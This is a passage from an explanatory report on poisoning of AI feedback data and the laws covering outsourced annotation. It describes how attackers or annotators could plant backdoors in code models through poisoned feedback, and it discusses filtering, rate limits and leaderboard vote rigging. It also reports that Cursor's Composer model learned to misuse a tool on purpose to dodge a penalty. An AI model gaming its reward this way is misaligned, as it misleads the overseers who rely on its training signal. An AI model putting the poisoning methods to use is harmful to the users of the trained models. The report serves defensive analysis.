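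A separate reward model is another obstacle for attackers, as it is for dishonest annotators. KTO trains the main model directly on the answer the attacker approved. When developers use a reward model instead, the main model can't be rewarded for claiming that wags exist if it never makes that claim. But models sometimes write insecure code even without an attack, and a corrupted reward model could make it more common.

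Cursor comes closer in one respect, because it trains on users' reactions within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. But each round draws on billions of tokens of use, and Cursor tests every version for lower quality before releasing it. One of its rewards still had a loophole, because Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make that mistake on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty.

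Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) had already tried this on code generators in *FDI*. They planted three backdoors in a 350-million-parameter model by poisoning nine examples, or 0.01% of one batch of feedback. When the trigger was present, the backdoors worked in 20.5% to 68.6% of attempts. The attackers could submit corrected code, which gave them more power than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button would. At that poisoning rate, the backdoors disappeared after one or two further rounds of clean training, but they came back when the attacker repeated the poisoning.

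### An anonymous user and a paid annotator

| | Anonymous user | Paid annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Hundreds of millions on the largest chatbots | About 30,000 working in a given week at Mercor |
| Identity | Often only an email address or phone number | Usually an identity document and a skills test |
| Reach per person | One rating at a time in a very large pool | A noticeable share of a small dataset, sometimes including prompts and answers |
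| Cost of entry | Nothing, or a subscription | Time spent on tests and checks, or the price of someone else's account |
| Traceability | An account and an internet address, if the developer keeps them with the rating | A name, payment records and the vendor's logs |

An annotator who makes one comparison a minute produces 2,400 in a 40-hour week, or 2.4% of a set of 100,000. The same number of ratings from a user would be 0.024% of a pool of ten million. But ordinary users rate so rarely that one who rates constantly has far more influence than most. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, someone who left 200 hearts would match the number other people leave on 200,000 messages.

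A user can also open more accounts without a background check. Sun and colleagues estimated that about ten malicious accounts could plant a backdoor in a system with 100,000 users who share their data, if each account gave as much feedback as an honest one. Ten accounts would cost $1,000 a year at the price they quote for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that costs $100 a year. Annotators are easier to trace and have a job to lose, but each one can do more damage. For most developers, a dishonest annotator on a small expert project is probably a bigger danger than malicious users.

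### Filtering and rate limits

The obvious defence is to remove bad ratings before training. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that it helps to look at a user's whole record. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages using labels from simulated users, half of whom mislabelled 80% of their messages. Without filtering, the classifier was wrong 31% of the time. Removing suspicious examples one by one cut this to 19%, and also removing users with too many suspicious examples cut it to 12%. Meta planned to filter feedback on its public chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), by user for this reason.

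Nearly half of the examples the combined filter removed were honest. When users submitted only subtle, unsafe messages and called them all safe, the filter raised the error rate to 28%, from 21% with no filter. Someone who rates honestly except when one company comes up would have a good record, much like the annotator who passes nearly every gold question.

In Meta's later work on hearts, Han and colleagues relied less on filtering. They tried removing ratings that favoured unsafe answers but saw little improvement, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That is reasonable for abusive answers, but a safety reward may not penalise a polite false claim about share prices.

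Limiting how often each account can rate answers works much like capping each annotator's labels. At five ratings per account each week, an attacker who wanted to contribute 200 would need 40 accounts for one week or one account for 40 weeks. Developers can also look for coordinated accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for sudden bursts, ratings at fixed intervals, and changes confined to one region, such as a 400% jump in five-star ratings.

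Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes on their anonymous answers, has dealt with a similar problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated by simulation that 696 dishonest votes could move the second-placed model to first. Casting them would take about 45,000 interactions because the site chooses models at random, so logins and rate limits make cheating much harder. They would protect an ordinary chatbot less, because the attacker always gets the target model and might submit 200 ratings with a few hundred prompts. Even on the Arena, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that filtering votes reduced the manipulation without eliminating it.

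### Account history and delay

A developer could also give more weight to ratings from established accounts. If a new account's rating counted for a tenth of an old one's, an attacker with new accounts would need 2,000 ratings to match 200 from old accounts. But newcomers may notice problems that regular users have got used to, and people can buy old accounts, as they do on annotation platforms.

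Weighting ratings by an account's history also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID, as it does with chats, and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects users but could make it harder to find and remove everything a malicious account contributed. A compromise would be to calculate a trust score before separating the feedback from the ID, and to keep a random label that links an account's ratings to each other but not to a name.

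Holding ratings back for a month would give the developer time to spot linked accounts and cancel their ratings. It would also expose some false claims, since anyone can check a month later whether the S&P 500 fell 9%. The delay would do little to expose insecure code, which looks no worse after a month, and it would be a problem for a company like Cursor. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the current version of Composer, because training on reactions to an older version is harder and more likely to overdo a change.

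None of these account checks would have prevented the GPT-4o problem, since its raters were real people giving honest opinions. A developer could instead use a thumbs-down only to find answers worth examining, and have a specialist decide the right answer. This would stop users from rewarding a false claim directly, but would also send more of their conversations to annotators.

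## Laws and official guidance on outsourced data work

Sending conversations to outside reviewers creates legal duties for the developer and the vendor, and sometimes for the annotator. Most of these duties concern personal data. Hardly any law addresses whether the feedback is honest, and the official guidance on this is voluntary.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it addresses | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
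| GDPR | Binding | Companies that handle personal data in the EU or serve people there | Applies since May 2018 |
| US bulk data rule | Binding | US companies and individuals | April 2025; audit duties from October 2025 |
| US and allied guidance on AI data security | Advice | Mainly organisations that use AI | May 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Developers that sign it | July 2025 |
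| California's SB 53 and AB 2013 | Binding | AI developers | January 2026 |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Bill in committee | Chatbot providers | Introduced October 2026 |

### The GDPR and the chain of companies

The GDPR gives most responsibility to the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a developer sends users' chats to a vendor for rating, the developer is normally the controller and the vendor is a processor. A vendor that reused the chats for its own product would become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis.

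Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a developer acting as a data controller may use only vendors (processors) that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and the two must have a written contract. The vendor must follow the developer's documented instructions, bind its workers to confidentiality, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends. It also needs the developer's written permission before it brings in a subcontractor. If the developer gives general permission in advance, the vendor must tell it about each planned change of subcontractor so that it can object. The subcontractor takes on the same data protection duties, and the vendor remains liable to the developer if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

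Article 32 requires both companies to choose security measures that suit the risk. It gives encryption and regular testing as examples but sets no fixed list, so a regulator often decides only after a failure whether the measures were good enough. Breaking either article can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for unlawful transfers abroad.

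### One chat, three countries

Suppose a user in Vienna tells a chatbot about her depression. The developer's Irish subsidiary, which provides the chatbot in Europe, sends the chat to an annotation platform in the US. The platform shows it to a freelancer in another country whose privacy protection the European Commission hasn't recognised as adequate.

The Irish company needs a legal basis for the review and, because the chat concerns health, a further exception such as explicit consent. It also has to tell users what kinds of companies receive their data and that some are outside the EU.

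It can send the chat to the US under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in 2023, if the platform has joined. Otherwise, the companies can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a set of ready-made terms, and assess whether American law would prevent the platform from following them.

European regulators treat remote viewing from abroad as a transfer, so the freelancer's access is a further transfer even if the text never leaves a server in Virginia. The platform therefore needs terms that give the chat similar protection in the freelancer's country.

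The freelancer's legal status is less clear. An employee who works under the platform's authority counts as part of the platform, but an independent contractor with their own laptop looks more like a subcontractor. On that view, the platform needs an Article 28 contract with every annotator and the Irish company's permission to use them. An online form could handle the contracts, but the Irish company's right to object to new subcontractors would mean little if several thousand people joined the project in a week and it never learned who they were. A platform that insists its annotators are independent when they ask for employment rights would also struggle to argue that they count as staff under privacy law.

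If the freelancer has rented out the account, the platform's contract is not with the person doing the work, and the chat may be in a fourth country. The renter's access is probably a personal data breach, but no reporting deadline starts until someone discovers it. Once the platform finds out, it must tell the Irish company without undue delay. The Irish company then has 72 hours to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

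The user can complain to the Austrian regulator or claim compensation, but she would first have to suspect that someone had read her chat. The inquiries into Meta's glasses and the complaints against Scale AI may show how strictly regulators apply these duties to annotation work.

The GDPR doesn't protect most of the other material in the feedback pipeline, such as a grading list for lease reviews or a prompt about an invented tenant, because it isn't personal data. Its accuracy principle covers only facts about people, so an annotator who deliberately rates insecure code as better doesn't breach it.

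### The US rule on bulk data

The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data by Countries* (2025) is a national security rule that limits who can get large amounts of data about Americans. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and its audit requirements on 5 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security*. It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data by Countries*.

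The restrictions apply to dealings with "covered persons", who include foreigners living mainly in one of the six countries and companies based there. Residence generally matters more than nationality, so a Russian citizen living in Germany isn't normally covered, but one living in Moscow is. A company can't avoid the rule by calling its annotators independent contractors, because the rule treats paid work by contractors as a vendor agreement and restricts those agreements in the same way as employment.

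A dataset counts as bulk once it passes a threshold within 12 months:

| Type of data | Threshold | Where it might appear in feedback work |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 Americans | Face scans from annotators' identity checks |
| Precise location, to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 US devices | Location data attached to photos |
| Health data | More than 10,000 Americans | Chats about symptoms or treatment |
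| Financial data | More than 10,000 Americans | Uploaded bank statements |
| Linked identifiers | More than 100,000 Americans | Names stored with internet addresses |

Chats could reach the health threshold fairly quickly. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found personal health information in 21.31% of ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, about 47,000 chats from different Americans would be enough, and an annotator who read 2,000 a week would pass that number in about 24 weeks. But the rule counts the ability to read data as access, so an annotator whose account can open the whole project could pass the threshold on the first day. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies.

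The rule covers anonymised and even encrypted data, but not lists that contain only names, email addresses and phone numbers, however long they are. So Scale AI's public spreadsheets of annotators' names and email addresses would probably have fallen outside it.

A developer might argue that chats are exempt as "personal communications". The definition covers postal, telephone and other personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and it doesn't mention chatbots. The argument seems stronger for a user's original message than for a developer's paid delivery of 50,000 such messages to a vendor, but the wording is open to dispute.

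The rule lets a US company give covered persons bulk data to annotate under a vendor or employment agreement if the company follows security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This doesn't apply to human genetic and similar biological data, which the company can't share with them. The company also can't substitute its own controls, even if it considers them just as good. CISA's requirements are meant to keep covered persons from seeing the data in a readable form that could be linked to individuals. An annotator has to read a chat to rate it, so in practice the company would need to redact the chat thoroughly or give the work to someone else.

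The rule for sales is stricter. A US vendor can't sell or license bulk data about Americans to a Chinese AI developer at all. It can still sell tasks and grading criteria that contain no personal data. These may make up much of the trade between American vendors and Chinese developers.

The rule's largest gap for outsourced work concerns foreign vendors. In one of its examples, a US company hires a foreign vendor that isn't a covered person, and the vendor, without the company's knowledge, gives the data to an employee who is one. The US company hasn't broken the rule unless it arranged this to evade the restrictions. When a US company sells bulk data abroad, the rule requires the contract to forbid resale, but this requirement doesn't apply to vendor agreements. A developer that wants to stop its vendor in Nairobi from hiring someone in Moscow has to add that restriction to the contract.

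A US vendor that controls access to a client's data and employs a covered person to handle it is responsible if it knew or reasonably should have known that person's status. Liability is less clear when someone in Russia works through a rented American account. The vendor could be liable if it ignored obvious warnings, but might not be if a well-prepared renter deceived it. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) concerns schemes that affected more than 70 US companies. Those schemes involved remote IT work rather than annotation, but disguised remote workers are clearly a problem.

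Companies that give covered persons restricted access must commission an independent audit every year and have a responsible person certify their compliance. *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) advises completing the first round by October 2026. An existing audit can count only if it expressly covers the rule's requirements, so an ordinary SOC 2 report wouldn't be enough. Companies must keep the reports for at least ten years and show them to the government on request, but they don't have to publish them.

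Charfoos and colleagues also say the certifying officer must confirm that the company authenticates its vendors' identities. A vendor could face conflicting pressures, since American security rules encourage closer identity checks while, according to the complaints in Europe, Scale's checks already go too far.

### Advice on poisoned data

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, deals much more directly with dishonest feedback. It is advice, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

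The agencies recommend digital signatures for the datasets used in RLHF and other training after the first stage. A digital signature is a code that shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Each person who revises the data should sign the new version, and the developer should keep a change log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The agencies also want user feedback to have the same security as training data, with new tests each time a developer adds it to a model.

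Signatures would make it much harder for an intruder to alter finished labels unnoticed. If each signature also identified the annotator, a developer that caught a saboteur could find and remove all of that person's work. But a label would still carry a valid signature if the annotator chose the worse answer, and if someone rented an account, the signature would identify the account's owner instead of the person who did the work.

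The advice on finding poisoned data is weaker. The agencies suggest removing statistical outliers, but such filters mostly failed in the poisoning experiments. They also propose adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, though results from Hillel and colleagues suggest that this may take far more clean data than a developer would expect. The agencies do say that this method works only when there are few poisoned examples.

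They also treat a sudden fall in performance as a sign of attack and a slow decline as ordinary drift, caused by changes in the world since training. A backdoor may cause neither, because it stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

The agencies say buyers should strongly consider requiring outside suppliers to certify formally that their data contains no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known material, a vendor that never looks for false labels can sign it honestly, while one with a good detection team may have to refuse. A buyer would learn more by asking how the vendor searched and how many planted errors it found. The agencies similarly say that suppliers should ideally provide test results for their filters.

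### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act's rules on these models.

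The code's security measures focus on unreleased model weights. Signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights or the systems that control access to them. These checks cover contractors who maintain those systems but leave out nearly all annotators. The code also calls for checking training data for signs of tampering, but it doesn't set a method or an acceptable error rate.

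The code's safety provisions can increase outsiders' access. Developers often have to bring in independent evaluators, who may need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. This is good for testing, but it creates more accounts of the kind a Discord group used to get into Claude Mythos Preview. The evaluators' employers don't sign the code, so the developer has to require suitable security from them by contract.

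### New and proposed American rules

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed it and whether it contains personal information. For labelled data, they must describe the types of label. They don't have to name the labelling vendor, explain how it chose its annotators or estimate how many labels were wrong.

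SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. It also protects some whistleblowers, mainly a developer's own employees who work on serious safety risks, so an annotator at a vendor would usually have to rely on other laws for protection.

Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that New Jersey's A5607 would restrict the use of chat logs for training and generally limit their storage to two years. Fewer real conversations would then reach annotators, although developers could still pay people to write fictional ones. The bill would also make providers liable for injuries from their chatbots even if they had taken all reasonable care. A person harmed by a poisoned model might therefore only need to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, not that the developer had checked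 its vendor badly. The bill was still in an Assembly committee in mid-November 2026.

Senator Ruben Gallego's amendment to the annual defence bill would require military contractors to certify their sources of AI data (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which left it available for later debate without adopting it.

### Why a leak requires notice and a false label doesn't

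Breach notification laws exist so that people can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit after learning that a thief has their Social Security number. Every US state has such a law, which usually applies when someone obtains a name together with sensitive details such as a driving licence or bank account number. The GDPR covers any kind of personal data, but it requires a company to tell the affected people only when the risk to them is high.

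Breach notification laws apply to vendors. Since January 2026, California has generally required companies to notify people affected by a breach within 30 days, with extra time allowed to determine its extent. Mercor took about twelve weeks to notify workers whose data an intruder had stolen. Courts may have to decide how much extra time a review of stolen files justifies, regardless of how the existing suits against Mercor end.

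An intruder at a vendor might copy 5,000 workers' identity documents and also reverse 600 preference labels on questions about one medicine. The vendor would have to notify the workers. If the prompts were invented, breach laws wouldn't require it to tell anyone about the reversed labels, because they expose nobody's personal data. Its contract may require it to tell the developer, but only if the contract covers altered data as well as stolen data. The people most at risk are future users who ask about the medicine, and they can't be identified yet.

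Laws on AI incidents mostly apply once something has gone badly wrong. SB 53 requires reports of events such as tampering with model weights that causes death or injury. Signatories to the EU code report serious harm and serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that found the 600 labels before anyone was hurt could probably retrain the model without telling the public, even if it had already released the faulty version.

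The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating label quality. Article 10 mentions annotation and labelling, and requires training data to be suitable and as free of errors as possible. But it covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than general chatbots, and it doesn't require developers to disclose errors they find. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, in some cases until December 2027.

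A public duty to report every false label would be unworkable, because honest annotators disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. A narrower duty could apply when a developer confirms deliberate manipulation in data used to train a released model. Developers can already ask for something similar in their contracts. For example, a contract could require a vendor to tell the developer within three days when it finds a rented-out account or removes a worker for manipulation, and to list the labels involved. The developer could then recheck those labels before the next round of training.
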